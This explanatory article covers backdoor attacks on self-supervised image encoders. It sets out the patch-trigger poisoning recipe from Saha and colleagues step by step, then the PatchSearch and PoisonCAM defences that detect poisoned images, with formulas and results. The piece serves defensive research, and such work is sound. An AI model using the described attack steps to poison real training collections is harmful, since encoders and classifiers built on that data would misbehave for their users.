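# Finding poisoned images in self-supervised training data without labels, by clustering and local image regions

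## How can unlabelled images plant a backdoor in an image encoder?

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Developers train an encoder once on a large collection of images and then reuse it for different tasks. For example, a classifier for dog breeds and a classifier for vehicles can both take the same encoder's embeddings as input, and each then needs only a small labelled dataset of its own. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. An attacker can plant a backdoor by slipping altered images into the training collection, which is called data poisoning. A defender looking for those images often has no labels, no subset of the collection known to be clean, and no idea what the trigger looks like.

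Encoders of this kind mostly come from self-supervised learning, which means training a model on unlabelled data with a task derived from the data itself. In a common task for images, the training program makes two views of one picture by taking two random crops, resizing them, and randomly flipping them, shifting their colours, turning them grey or blurring them. Training then adjusts the network so that the two views get similar embeddings. Position, colour and framing differ between the views, so the embedding has to reflect what they have in common, which is usually the object in the picture. Photographs of the same kind of thing therefore end up with similar embeddings, even without labels.

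Three self-supervised training methods recur in research on backdoors. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) introduced MoCo, which trains an encoder to represent two views of one image similarly, and differently from a long queue of other images. *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) introduced BYOL, which doesn't compare the image with others. Instead, one network sees one view and predicts the output that a slowly updated copy of itself gives for the second. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a masked autoencoder that is trained to fill in the missing pixels of an image after about 75% of it is hidden, without comparing views.

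MoCo's objective fits on one line. Let s₊ be the similarity between the embeddings of the two views, measured by their dot product, and let s₁ to s_K be the similarities between the first view and K other images in the queue. Training minimises

$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{(s_j - s_+)/\tau}\Big)$$

where τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. The loss is small when two views of one image resemble each other more than they resemble anything in the queue. Any feature that survives the cropping and recolouring, and that few other images share, helps to lower it. In an ordinary photograph that feature is the object, but a small square with a fixed pattern would do just as well.

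### The attack

Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, turned this into an attack. The attacker only needs to put images where a collection script will find them, and needs no access to the training run or knowledge of the network's architecture. This condition is not hard to meet. Saha and colleagues note that the encoder SEER was trained on a billion public Instagram images, and that checking such a collection by hand would cost about as much as labelling it.

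1. The attacker chooses a target category, say Rottweilers, and a trigger, which in these experiments is a square of blurred colours made by enlarging a random 4×4 grid of pixels. The attacker pastes the square at a random position on photographs of Rottweilers and publishes them.
2. A developer gathers images from the web, the altered ones among them, and trains an encoder on the lot without labels.
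3. Someone freezes the encoder and trains a simple classifier on its embeddings, using clean and correctly labelled images. None of these images carries the square.
4. The attacker pastes the square on a picture of something else, and the classifier labels it a Rottweiler.

The poisoned images really do show Rottweilers, nobody writes a false label, and the person who trains the classifier makes no mistake. The encoder links the square to the category by placing any image with the square close to the Rottweilers. When Saha and colleagues plotted the embeddings in two dimensions, test images with the trigger clustered around the target category in the backdoored encoder but were scattered among all ten plotted categories in a clean one. A classifier that learns to separate Rottweilers from other categories using the backdoored encoder will therefore also classify images with the square as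 Rottweilers.

Training the classifier on more clean labelled images at step 3 does not remove the link. With ten times as many labelled images, the average number of images wrongly assigned to the target category rose from 461 to 606 for MoCo v2 (a later version of MoCo) and from 1,442 to 1,872 for BYOL.

A related attack works on models trained on pairs of images and captions, such as CLIP. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) poisoned only 0.01% of such a dataset, 300 pairs out of three million, and reached a 50% success rate when CLIP classified images directly from text descriptions. This poison rate is not comparable with the one for image-only training, because an attacker who writes the captions can attach the target's name to any picture, whereas in image-only training the attacker has to start from pictures that already show the target category.

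### The standard test

Later work on defences mostly reuses the experimental design of Saha and colleagues, as adapted by Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023) in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*. The dataset is ImageNet-100, a random selection of 100 ImageNet classes with about 127,000 training images and 5,000 validation images (50 per class). The trigger measures 50×50 pixels, about 5% of a 224×224 image. Each class has roughly 1,300 training images, so poisoning half of one class, or about 650 images, gives a poison rate of 0.5% of the whole dataset, and poisoning the full class gives 1.0%.

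After training, the experimenters freeze the encoder and fit a linear probe, a single-layer classifier, on a clean 1% of the labelled training images, which comes to about 13 per class. They then run the validation images through it twice, once as they are and once with the trigger pasted on. Accuracy on the second set is the patched accuracy. For the attack success rate they count false positives, meaning images from the other 99 classes that the probe assigns to the target category, and divide by the number of such images:

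attack success rate = 100 × false positives / 4,950

Tejankar and colleagues measured an average of 1,709 false positives (34.5%) at a 0.5% poison rate for an undefended ViT-B (a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small units called tokens) trained with MoCo v3. At a 1.0% poison rate, the false positive rate was 51.2%. The same network trained on clean data produced 27 false positives (0.5%) through ordinary mistakes, and we can hardly expect a defence to go lower.

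Accuracy on patched images also needs a clean model as a baseline. The clean ViT-B's accuracy fell from 70.5% on unaltered images to 64.6% on images with the square, presumably because the square hides part of the picture. The backdoored ViT-B's accuracy fell from 70.6% to 46.9%. A perfect defence would raise that 46.9% only to about 64.6%. Ordinary testing does not reveal the attack because the two models score almost the same on unaltered images.

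The averages from the original experiments show the same pattern for the methods that compare views. MSF, in the table below, is a variant of BYOL that also pulls an image towards its nearest neighbours. Jigsaw and RotNet are older methods. Jigsaw trains a network to put shuffled pieces of an image in order, and RotNet trains one to recognise how far an image is rotated.

| Method | Accuracy on unaltered images, clean → backdoored encoder | Patched accuracy, clean → backdoored | False positives with trigger, clean → backdoored |
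|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 49.9% → 50.1% | 47.0% → 42.5% | 23 → 461 |
| BYOL | 60.0% → 61.6% | 53.2% → 38.9% | 15 → 1,442 |
| MSF | 59.0% → 60.1% | 54.6% → 39.6% | 13 → 830 |
| Jigsaw | 19.2% → 20.2% | 17.0% → 17.8% | 47 → 58 |
| RotNet | 20.3% → 20.3% | 17.4% → 13.7% | 49 → 63 |

These are averages over ten pairs of target category and trigger, and results vary widely between pairs. With BYOL, the attack produced 3,682 false positives for gas masks and 289 for vacuum cleaners. With MSF, it produced 2,520 for ambulances but failed on Rottweilers, with 14 false positives against 15 for the clean encoder. Results also differ between training runs. Tejankar and colleagues repeated the attack with the same small convolutional network, ResNet-18, and the same poison rate. They got 703 false positives for MoCo v2 and 2,080 for BYOL, compared with 461 and 1,442 in the earlier paper. A gap of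 a few percentage points between two defences tested in different papers may therefore mean very little.

The attack's strength depends on how many images are poisoned and how concentrated they are in one category. For MoCo v2, the average count rose to 1,683 when Saha and colleagues poisoned the whole target category. At a poisoning rate of 0.05%, around 65 images, it was almost as low as for a clean encoder. In another experiment, they spread the square over 5% of the training set, about 6,500 images from all categories. Accuracy on patched images was only about five points lower than a clean encoder's, which fits the idea that the square has to appear with one category for the encoder to associate the two.

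On the full 1,000-class ImageNet, the attack at a poisoning rate of 0.1% raised false positives for the target class, Rottweiler, from 52 to 1,013. The five classes most often predicted for images with the trigger were all dog breeds, including Rottweiler. The backdoor had moved images towards a region of similar classes, so counting false positives only for the target understates the damage when a dataset has many classes that look alike.

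### Why the square sticks to the category

The attack was first attributed to cropping, an explanation that turned out to be unsupported and possibly wrong. An earlier version of *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* proposed that one view of a poisoned photograph might contain the square and the other only the dog, and that training would then teach the encoder to represent the two similarly.

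For the final version they tested this by giving one branch of MoCo v2 the poisoned image and the other the clean original, so that the trigger square always appeared in exactly one view. If the cropping explanation were right, the attack should have worked best under this condition, but the average number of false positives fell from 461 to 52. They also tried adding images from random categories with the square in both views, to teach the encoder what the square looks like, and the average was 47. This second result is harder to interpret because spreading the square over many categories also weakens its tie to the target, but the first alone is fairly strong evidence against the cropping explanation.

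Saha and colleagues now favour a different explanation, though it remains a hypothesis. The square hardly changes from one view to the next, while a dog changes a lot, so detecting the square is an easy way to satisfy the training objective. Because the square occurs only alongside the target category, the encoder learns to treat it as a feature of that category, strong enough to outweigh everything else in a test image. The queue of other images is not essential to the attack, which works better on BYOL, which has no queue, than on MoCo v2.

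If matching two views is what lets the trigger in, then methods that do not match views should resist the attack. Jigsaw and RotNet do resist it, but this is weak evidence because their encoders reach only about 20% accuracy under this test, and a weak encoder may fail to learn the trigger along with much else. Tracking by Tejankar and colleagues of one BYOL encoder through training, with Rottweilers as the target, suggests this is a real concern. At epoch 20, the encoder had 27% accuracy on unaltered images and the trigger produced 73 false positives. By epoch 60, accuracy had risen to 53% and the trigger produced 3,145 false positives.

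The masked autoencoder is a better comparison because it is accurate and isn't trained to match views. The attack raised its false positives only from 13 to 82. But Saha and colleagues had retrained this whole network on the labelled images instead of fitting a linear probe, and they said that this fine-tuning might account for the difference. Later results from Tejankar and colleagues help separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the training task. Fine-tuning a backdoored MoCo v3 encoder cut its false positives from 1,709 to 686. A fine-tuned masked autoencoder with the same architecture had 98, though over four target categories instead of ten and with a longer fine-tuning schedule. So fine-tuning helps, but the training task probably explains a good part of the resistance.

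### Two kinds of defender

A defender's options depend on what they have access to. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), distinguishes defenders who can inspect the training data from those who have only the model.

A developer who gathered the images and trained the encoder can look for the poisoned images, delete them and train again. Someone who downloads a finished encoder doesn't have the training images, so they can only probe the network for odd behaviour or alter it. They also face a wider range of attacks, since an attacker may have tampered with the encoder's weights directly and left no trace in any dataset.

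Tejankar and colleagues designed PatchSearch, a method for finding poisoned training images, for a developer who has the training data but no labels and no trusted data, meaning data known to be free of poison. The developer also does not know the trigger or the target category. They assume the trigger is a small patch pasted onto the image, which is not true of attacks that use faint patterns spread over the whole image.

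Trusted data is banned because developers are likely to have little of it. Saha and colleagues had proposed a defence that trains a fresh "student" network to imitate the backdoored encoder on clean images only, so that the student is never exposed to the trigger. With a quarter of ImageNet-100 as trusted data, this reduced false positives from 1,683 to 38 but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 50.1% to 44.6%. With 5%, accuracy fell to 32.1%. The defence neutralises the backdoor in both cases, but a developer who scraped the collection because clean data was scarce is unlikely to have a quarter of it vetted.

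### Why defences for labelled data do not carry over

Researchers had already studied backdoors in supervised classifiers for years, and one of their methods seems at first as if it should transfer. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that also needs no trusted data. In the attacks it studies, the attacker adds a trigger to pictures of one class and labels them as another, for example by labelling a stop sign with a sticky note on it as a speed limit sign. The trained network gives this image and a real speed limit sign the same classification, but it relies on different features for each, and the difference should show in its internal activations.

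To find it, they used k-means clustering, a standard way of sorting points into k groups. It starts with k centres, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Each round reduces the total squared distance between the points and their centres. The user must choose k, and the result can depend on where the centres start.

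Activation Clustering trains a classifier on the untrusted data, records the activations of its last hidden layer for every training image, and groups them by class. Within each class it compresses the activations to about ten dimensions and runs k-means with k = 2. K-means returns two clusters whether or not the class is poisoned, so a further check must decide whether either one is suspect. The simplest check compares sizes, because clean classes tended to split roughly in half (70 to 30 at worst) while poisoned ones split into a large clean cluster and a small poisoned one. A slower and more reliable check removes a cluster, retrains the classifier without it, and tests whether the new classifier assigns the removed images to another class. The clustering separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy on handwritten digits with 10% poison, and with 100% accuracy on traffic signs.

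Tejankar and colleagues reject the method for self-supervised learning because unlabelled data has no classes to split. Running k-means with k = 2 on the whole collection would not work either, because 650 poisoned images among 127,000 are far too few to determine how it divides the images.

Even with labels, a defender would struggle to detect the attack of Saha and colleagues. The poisoned images really do show the target category, so a retrained classifier that labelled them Rottweilers would be correct, and the slower check would clear them. Comparing cluster sizes would also fail. At the 0.5% poison rate, half of the target category carries the trigger, so a perfect separation would give two equal clusters, as a clean class would. At 1.0%, the whole category is poisoned, so it contains no clean images to separate from the poisoned ones.

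Even without labels, poisoned images lie close together in the encoder's embedding space, because they share the same subject and the same trigger square. A defender can therefore cluster the embeddings into many small groups and expect most of the poisoned images to fall in a few of them. But every cluster contains similar images, so a tight group of Rottweilers is not evidence of an attack. The defender also has to find out whether a small region of the image, rather than the dog, determines the image's position in the embedding space.

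A tool for that exists in the supervised literature. *Grad-CAM* (2016) describes a way to show which regions of an image mattered for a classifier's decision. The last convolutional layer of a network computes a set of activation channels, each a coarse grid of values laid over the image. For a chosen class c with score y, Grad-CAM measures how strongly y responds to each channel A, averages that response over the grid to get a weight α for the channel, and adds the weighted channels together, keeping only positive values:

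$$\text{map}_c = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k^c = \text{average over the grid of } \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k}$$

Grad-CAM produces a heatmap that is bright where the image contributed to the score for class c. A square trigger covers about 5% of the picture and strongly affects the output, so in a poisoned image the bright spot should fall on the trigger. Grad-CAM needs a class score, but a self-supervised encoder outputs only an embedding, so PatchSearch uses k-means clusters in place of classes.

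## How does PatchSearch find poisoned images by clustering?

In PatchSearch, the developer first trains an encoder on all the suspect images, including the poisoned ones. The developer then uses this encoder to find the poisoned images, deletes them, and trains a second encoder on the rest. The first encoder is used only for the search and is never deployed. It has to contain the backdoor because the search looks for image regions that trigger the backdoor.

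PatchSearch therefore works better with a badly backdoored encoder than with a resistant one. When Tejankar and colleagues ran the search with a ResNet-18 trained with MoCo v2, on which the attack is fairly weak, only about half of the 20 highest-ranked images were poisoned. So they cleaned the dataset using a ViT-B trained with MoCo v3, then trained the ResNet-18 on the cleaned data. The two encoders can differ in architecture and training method. They also trained the search encoder without i-CutMix, a way of mixing training images that weakens backdoors.

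The first encoder may not need full training either. Tejankar and colleagues tracked the attack through BYOL training and suggest stopping once the attack is roughly as strong as it will be at the end. But a defender can't tell when that happens, because measuring the attack requires the trigger. The backdoor was working by epoch 60 when the target was Rottweilers, but when the target was ambulances, the trigger produced only 285 false positives at epoch 60 and 262 at epoch 80, then 1,042 at epoch 100. A developer who stopped early to save computing time could easily end up searching with an encoder that had barely learned the backdoor.

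### Clustering whole images

The encoder turns each training image into one embedding, and k-means sorts the embeddings into 1,000 clusters. Each cluster contains whole images, not patches. The defender uses small regions only after clustering, one per image, to test why an image was assigned to its cluster.

Dividing about 127,000 images into 1,000 clusters gives an average of 127 images per cluster and about ten clusters for each ImageNet-100 class. At a 0.5% poison rate, the 650 poisoned images could fill about five clusters. The exact number of clusters does not seem critical as long as there are enough. Qian, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking*, varied it from 100 to 2,000 for PoisonCAM, a later method that reuses much of PatchSearch. As the number increased, detection improved at first and then levelled off, while the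 search kept getting slower.

PatchSearch relies on the poisoned images falling into a few clusters, but the evidence for this is somewhat indirect. Tejankar and colleagues cite the two-dimensional plot by Saha and colleagues, which shows test images with the trigger, not the poisoned training images. The inference is still reasonable, because if adding the square moves a picture of a laptop close to the Rottweilers, a picture of a Rottweiler with the square should stay close to them too.

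PatchSearch tests whether pasting a piece of one image onto unrelated images moves them into that image's cluster, so the poisoned images don't need clusters to themselves. At the 0.5% rate, half of the Rottweilers are clean, and some of them may well share a cluster with the poisoned ones.

### Scoring one image

Suppose the defender wants to score a single image x, which k-means has put in cluster c. Grad-CAM can find the part of x that matters most for this assignment, with the cluster standing in for a class. A linear classifier computes a class score by multiplying the embedding with a list of weights for the class, and a cluster centre is a list of numbers of the same length. PatchSearch therefore uses the centre as the weights and the cosine similarity as the score:

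$$y^c(x) = \frac{f(x)\cdot \mu_c}{\lVert f(x)\rVert \, \lVert \mu_c\rVert}$$

Here f(x) is the embedding of the image and μ_c is the centre of its cluster. The score is 1 when the two point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. In a poisoned image the hottest region of the Grad-CAM heatmap should be the trigger, while in a clean photo of a dog it might be the face. The program cuts out the w × w square with the highest heatmap values as the candidate trigger. By default w is 60 pixels, so the square has room for a 50-pixel trigger and a little of its surroundings.

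Every image yields a candidate trigger, whether or not it is poisoned, because every heatmap has a hottest region. The next step separates a dog's face from a real trigger. The program pastes the candidate onto 1,000 other training images, called the flip test set, runs them through the encoder again, and assigns each to its nearest cluster. The poison score is the number of images that move into the cluster of x:

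$$\text{score}(x) = \#\{\, z \in X^f : c(z) \neq c(x) \ \text{ and } \ c(z \oplus t) = c(x) \,\}$$

In this formula, X^f is the flip test set, c(·) is the cluster of an image, and z ⊕ t is the image z with the candidate t pasted on it. Tejankar and colleagues illustrate the score in their slides with a flip test set of three images. Two move to the cluster of the source image and one stays in its own cluster, so the score is 2.

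If someone pastes a dog's face on an image of a lorry, most of the lorry is still visible, so the embedding should stay near those of other lorries. A trigger works on any background, which makes it useful to the attacker, and the poison score measures this property. Tejankar and colleagues took the idea from SentiNet, a defence for supervised classifiers that also cuts out an influential region and pastes it on other images. However, SentiNet checks images when the finished model is in use, and it requires the other images to come from a trusted source.

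PatchSearch does not need trusted images, partly because of how it picks the flip test set. It takes the images closest to the cluster centres, on average one per cluster. These images lie far from the cluster borders, so a patch needs a strong effect to move them to another cluster. A few may be poisoned, but this does little harm because an image already in the trigger's cluster cannot move there and so cannot add to the score.

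PatchSearch counts only moves into the source image's cluster. This matters because pasting any 60-pixel square hides about 7% of a picture, which alone may move the picture into a neighbouring cluster. In PoisonCAM, Qian and colleagues count every change of cluster. PatchSearch's stricter count can give a poisoned image a low score even when the program has cut out the right square. This happens if the image lands in a cluster of clean images, because its trigger then sends the flip images to the main poisoned cluster instead.

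How large the flip test set has to be depends on the target. Tejankar and colleagues tested five sizes with a ViT-B at a 0.5% poison rate and counted how many of the 20 highest-ranked images were really poisoned:

| Flip test images | Target: Rottweiler | Target: ambulance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 5% |
| 32 | 100% | 20% |
| 100 | 100% | 60% |
| 316 | 100% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 80% |

With ten images, the score can take only eleven values, so many candidates will tie. With 316 images, the results match those for 1,000 with about a third of the computation. The attack on ambulances is also weaker than the one on Rottweilers, with 749 false positives in the undefended ViT-B compared with 1,412, so a real ambulance trigger stands out less from the ordinary patches around it.

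The heatmap step is the most open to doubt. If Grad-CAM highlights the wrong place, the program cuts out a piece of fur or grass instead of the trigger, and a poisoned image gets the score of a clean one. Qian and colleagues ran PatchSearch on their own poisoned data and found that its heatmaps often spread over regions unrelated to the trigger. PatchSearch can tolerate some misses, because the later steps need only a few correctly located triggers, but it cannot detect when nearly all the heatmaps are wrong.

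### Searching 8,000 images instead of 127,000

Scoring an image takes a lot of compute because the encoder must run on all 1,000 flip test images. Scoring the whole dataset would take 127 million runs, equivalent to passing the dataset through the encoder 1,000 times, whereas training the ViT-B took 200 epochs. Nearly all of this compute would go to scoring clean images.

PatchSearch saves most of it with a greedy search over clusters. In each round the program picks two random images from every remaining cluster and scores them. A cluster's own score is the highest score of any image in it. The program then drops the 25% of clusters with the lowest scores and starts the next round with the rest, until none are left. The first round scores 2,000 images, the second 1,500, the third 1,125, and the total is

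$$2{,}000\,(1 + 0.75 + 0.75^2 + \dots) = \frac{2{,}000}{1 - 0.75} = 8{,}000$$

or about 6% of the dataset. With l clusters, s images per cluster and a fraction r dropped each time, the total is l × s / r, as long as the clusters don't run out of images.

Reducing 1,000 clusters to one takes about 24 rounds. A cluster that drops out in the first round has had two images scored, while one that lasts to the end has had nearly 50, if it contains that many. The few clusters full of poisoned images should therefore supply more than the 20 high-scoring images the next step needs.

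Because PatchSearch uses the highest score in a cluster, not the average, a single poisoned image is enough to keep the cluster in the search if the program draws that image. If half of a cluster is poisoned, two random draws include at least one poisoned image 75% of the time. If a quarter is poisoned, the chance is 44%. When early draws miss the poisoned images, the search may drop the cluster permanently.

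The ablations support this, though imperfectly. The results below are selected from a larger set by Tejankar and colleagues, and all are for one ViT-B with ambulances as the target.

| Clusters | Images scored per cluster and round | Clusters dropped per round | Share of dataset scored | Poisoned images in top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 25% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 100 | 8 | 25% | 2.6% | 0% |
| 100 | 10 | 25% | 3.3% | 100% |
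| 1,000 | 2 | 90% | 1.8% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 25% | 6.4% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 25% | 12.7% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 90% | 7.0% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 25% | 30.8% | 100% |

Tejankar and colleagues conclude that scoring more than 6% of the dataset usually works, and that drawing more images per cluster works better than running more rounds for the same effort. The default setting scored 6.4% of the dataset and got 80% right, while drawing eight images per cluster with a 90% cut scored 7.0% and got all 20 right. A larger first draw makes PatchSearch less likely to discard a poisoned cluster by accident.

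I would not read much more into individual cells, since the results vary erratically. With 100 clusters and a 17% cut, scoring four images per cluster found 80%, while scoring eight found none. Many of these outcomes are probably due to chance, so a defender who has enough compute should score more than the default 8,000 images.

On four RTX 3090 graphics cards, PatchSearch took an hour and a half for the ViT-B, compared with about 16 hours to train the encoder. The search itself adds little to the training time, but the full defence requires training an encoder twice.

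### From twenty patches to the whole dataset

The search ranks about 8,000 images and leaves the other 119,000 unscored. As an alternative, Tejankar and colleagues tried scoring every image and deleting the highest-ranked ones, with no further step. In some cases, this method could not remove most of the poisoned images without also removing a large number of clean ones.

A poisoned image scores low when the heatmap misses its trigger, and a clean image can score high when it contains a patch that behaves like a trigger. In another experiment, Tejankar and colleagues used a BYOL encoder trained on clean data to score every image in the clean training set. The strongest patch from the "chime" category flipped 690 images, and the strongest from the meerkat category flipped 356. These patches contain patterns that the encoder has learned to rely on.

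The ranking is much more reliable at the top. For the ViT-B at a 0.5% poison rate, the ten highest-ranked images were all poisoned, as were 96.5% of the top 20, but only 73.5% of the top 100. PatchSearch therefore uses only the patches from the top 20 images to train a small neural network, the poison classifier, to recognize the trigger.

The classifier is a cut-down ResNet-18 that labels an image as poisoned or not. PatchSearch makes its training examples from the suspect dataset. The original images serve as the clean examples. To make the poisoned examples, PatchSearch pastes one of the 20 patches at a random place on each of the same images, resized at random to between 20 and 80 pixels. Nearly all the patches contain the same trigger, but the background around it varies because the patches come from different photographs. The easiest way for the classifier to tell the two groups apart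 is therefore to learn to spot the trigger.

Some of the labels are wrong, because the "clean" examples still include the real poisoned images. Tejankar and colleagues reduce this noise by leaving out the 10% of samples ranked most poisonous. They also crop and recolour the training images heavily, and they stop training early, before the network can memorise the wrong labels. Training runs for at most 2,000 steps of 32 images, or 64,000 images, which is about a quarter of the originals and patched copies combined.

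Deciding when to stop training the classifier normally requires a validation set, a group of correctly labeled examples kept out of training, but this defender doesn't have one. PatchSearch builds a substitute from the ranking. It treats the top 20 images as poisoned and the bottom 20 as clean, and keeps all 40 out of the training set. Every 20 steps, it computes the classifier's F1 score on these images, 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. Training ends when the score has not changed for ten checks in a row. Tejankar and colleagues train five such classifiers and average their predictions to make the result more stable.

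The developer then runs the finished classifier on every image in the dataset and deletes those it labels as poisoned. Because the classifier uses only the pixels, not the clusters or heatmaps, it can catch poisoned images that the search never scored or for which Grad-CAM highlighted the wrong region. In experiments by Tejankar and colleagues, this step removed 98% to 99% of the poisoned images, along with a comparable number of clean ones.

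This design depends heavily on 20 patches. If most of them show something other than the trigger, such as wind chimes, the classifier will learn to recognise that instead. The substitute validation set won't reveal the mistake, because its "poisoned" half consists of the images the patches came from, so the classifier could still get a perfect F1 score.

A clean dataset is the extreme case, because none of its patches contains a trigger. PatchSearch has no step that checks whether the data is poisoned, so it always ranks the patches, takes the top 20 and trains a classifier on them. When Tejankar and colleagues ran it on clean data, it deleted about 6,000 images, or 5% of the training set, and accuracy on unaltered images fell slightly, from 70.5% to 69.2%. It had deleted only about 1,570 images from the poisoned dataset, nearly four times fewer. Presumably a classifier trained on 20 unrelated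 patches learns a vaguer pattern than one trained on 20 copies of the same square. A developer can guard against this by looking at the patches before deleting anything, since a repeated coloured square would be hard to miss.

On CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32 images in ten classes, the iterative search was enough without the classifier. With airplanes as the target, deleting the top 10% of clusters removed every poisoned image, although it must have removed many clean ones too.

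### Choosing the window without knowing the trigger's size

The default 60-pixel window suits the 50-pixel trigger used in the experiments, but a real defender could not arrange such a match. The search fails if the window is much too small or much too large. A 10-pixel window covers 0.2% of the image and contains only a small part of the trigger, so pasting it changes almost nothing and nearly every score is low. Pasting a 200-pixel window replaces 80% of each flip image with the source photograph, so the flip images move to the source's cluster whether or not there is a trigger, and nearly every score is high.

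At both extremes the scores are much alike. At the right size they should differ sharply, with a few very high scores for the triggers and low ones for everything else. Tejankar and colleagues therefore try several values of w and keep the one whose scores have the highest relative standard deviation, which is the standard deviation σ divided by the mean m:

$$\text{RSD} = \frac{\sigma}{m}$$

Dividing by the mean is necessary because larger windows produce larger scores for all images. In a made-up example, a well-chosen window gives 1% of images a score of 800 and the rest a score of 10, for a mean of about 18 and a standard deviation of about 79. An oversized window gives scores spread evenly between 600 and 900, for a mean of 750 and a standard deviation of about 87. The oversized window would be chosen on standard deviation alone, but the well-chosen window has the higher relative standard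 deviation, at 4.4 compared with 0.12.

Tejankar and colleagues tested the rule on window sizes from 10 to 200 pixels for two encoders, BYOL and MoCo v3, and two targets, Rottweilers and ambulances. Detection was best with windows of around 50 pixels, the true size of the trigger. In all four cases, the window size with the highest relative standard deviation also had the most poisoned images in the top 20. Four cases with a single trigger size would be weak evidence for a general rule on their own, but they also tested larger triggers, using BYOL with Rottweilers as the target. A 75-pixel trigger produced 1,588 false positives without a defence and 25 with PatchSearch, compared with 19 for a clean encoder. A 100-pixel trigger, which covers a fifth of the image, produced 2,482 without a defence and 35 with PatchSearch, compared with 15 for a clean encoder.

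An attacker could also paste several small copies of the trigger on each training image, so that together they cover about a quarter of the picture. A single window can then capture only one copy, but that is enough for PatchSearch. With five copies per image, PatchSearch reduced the average number of false positives from 1,997 to 42.

The rule requires the defender to repeat the search for every window size w. Each search takes up to an hour and a half, so trying ten sizes could take almost as long as training the encoder, although the clusters and heatmaps do not depend on w and need to be computed only once. The rule also works only if some square window fits the trigger, and Tejankar and colleagues further assume that the trigger is smaller than the objects in the picture.

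## How does PoisonCAM locate the trigger by masking parts of an image?

PatchSearch can only test the region that Grad-CAM highlights, so it misses the trigger whenever the heatmap is brightest somewhere else. Qian and colleagues designed PoisonCAM to find the trigger by trial and error instead. It covers one square of the image, runs the masked image through the encoder, and checks whether the image is still assigned to the same cluster. It repeats this test with a few hundred different squares.

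PoisonCAM assumes that the trigger determines where a poisoned image sits in the embedding space. If so, covering the trigger in a poisoned photograph of a Rottweiler should move the image out of the trigger's cluster. Covering an ear or a patch of grass should rarely do this, because the trigger is still visible.

However, the photograph still shows a Rottweiler when the trigger is covered. If k-means had put all the Rottweilers in one cluster, with and without the square, covering the square would leave the image in the same cluster. PoisonCAM therefore depends on the poisoned images being in clusters with few clean Rottweilers. Like PatchSearch, it sorts the images into 1,000 clusters, about ten per class, so poisoned and clean Rottweilers can fall into different clusters. If the attacker has poisoned the whole category, the dataset contains no clean Rottweilers, and the covered photograph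 has to move to another cluster, perhaps one of similar dogs. PatchSearch depends less on this separation because Grad-CAM measures what pulls an image towards its cluster centre, and the image doesn't have to leave the cluster.

### From random masks to an attention map

A mask is a grid the size of the image, with the value 1 inside a w × w square at a random position and 0 everywhere else. For an image x, PoisonCAM draws B masks, m₁ to m_B, and for each mask m_b makes a copy x_b with the pixels blanked out where m_b is 1. It runs each copy through the encoder f and finds its nearest cluster, c(x_b).

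The cluster that occurs most often among the copies serves as the reference:

$$c^* = \text{most frequent value among } c(x_1), \dots, c(x_B)$$

Most random squares leave most of the trigger visible, so for a poisoned image c* should be the trigger's cluster. Each copy then gets an outlier score:

$$s_b = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c(x_b) \neq c^* \\ \tilde{d}\big(f(x_b), \mu_{c^*}\big) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

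Here μ_{c*} is the centre of the majority cluster and d̃ is the distance to it, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A copy that changes cluster gets the full score, while one that stays in the cluster but moves towards its edge gets a partial score.

The last step combines the masks into an attention map (no relation to the attention layers of a transformer) by averaging them, each weighted by its score:

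$$A = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} s_b\, m_b$$

Dividing by the sum of the scores instead of by B would rescale the map without changing where its values are highest. The program cuts out the w × w square with the highest values as the candidate trigger.

Suppose the program draws only four masks for a poisoned photograph of a Rottweiler, and p is a pixel near the edge of the trigger.

| Mask | What it covers | Cluster of the copy | Outlier score | Value of the mask at p |
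|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole trigger | 88 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | The dog's ear | 417 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | A strip of the trigger and part of the dog's chest | 417 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 4 | Grass | 417 | 0.1 | 0 |

Three of the four copies land in cluster 417, so that is the majority cluster, and only the first copy has left it. The value of the map at p is

$$A(p) = \frac{1 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0}{4} = 0.35$$

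A pixel on the ear, which only the second mask covers, gets 0.2 / 4 = 0.05. The map's value at the trigger's edge is seven times that.

With real images, few masks are as well placed as the first one in this example. By default, PoisonCAM uses B = 256 masks, each w = 60 pixels wide. A mask of this size can take 27,225 positions on a 224-pixel image, and only 121 of them fully cover a 50-pixel trigger. If the positions are uniformly random, on average about one of the 256 masks covers the whole trigger and about 25 cover at least half of it. About a third of poisoned images get no mask that covers the whole trigger. PoisonCAM must therefore get much of its information from partly covered triggers, either because hiding half of the pattern is often enough to change the image's cluster or because doing so at least moves the image away from the centre.

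Uniform placement would also favour the middle of the image. A pixel at the centre lies under about 34 of the 256 windows, while a pixel near a corner, ten pixels from both edges, lies under about one. Since copies that stay in the majority cluster also get a score, central pixels can build up high values without any trigger nearby. The usual experiments would hardly reveal this problem because they keep the trigger away from the edges. Tejankar and colleagues, for example, paste it at random but leave a margin of 25% on every side. Dividing each pixel's total by the number of masks that cover it would be a simple correction for triggers near a corner.

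### Covering pixels does not switch off channels

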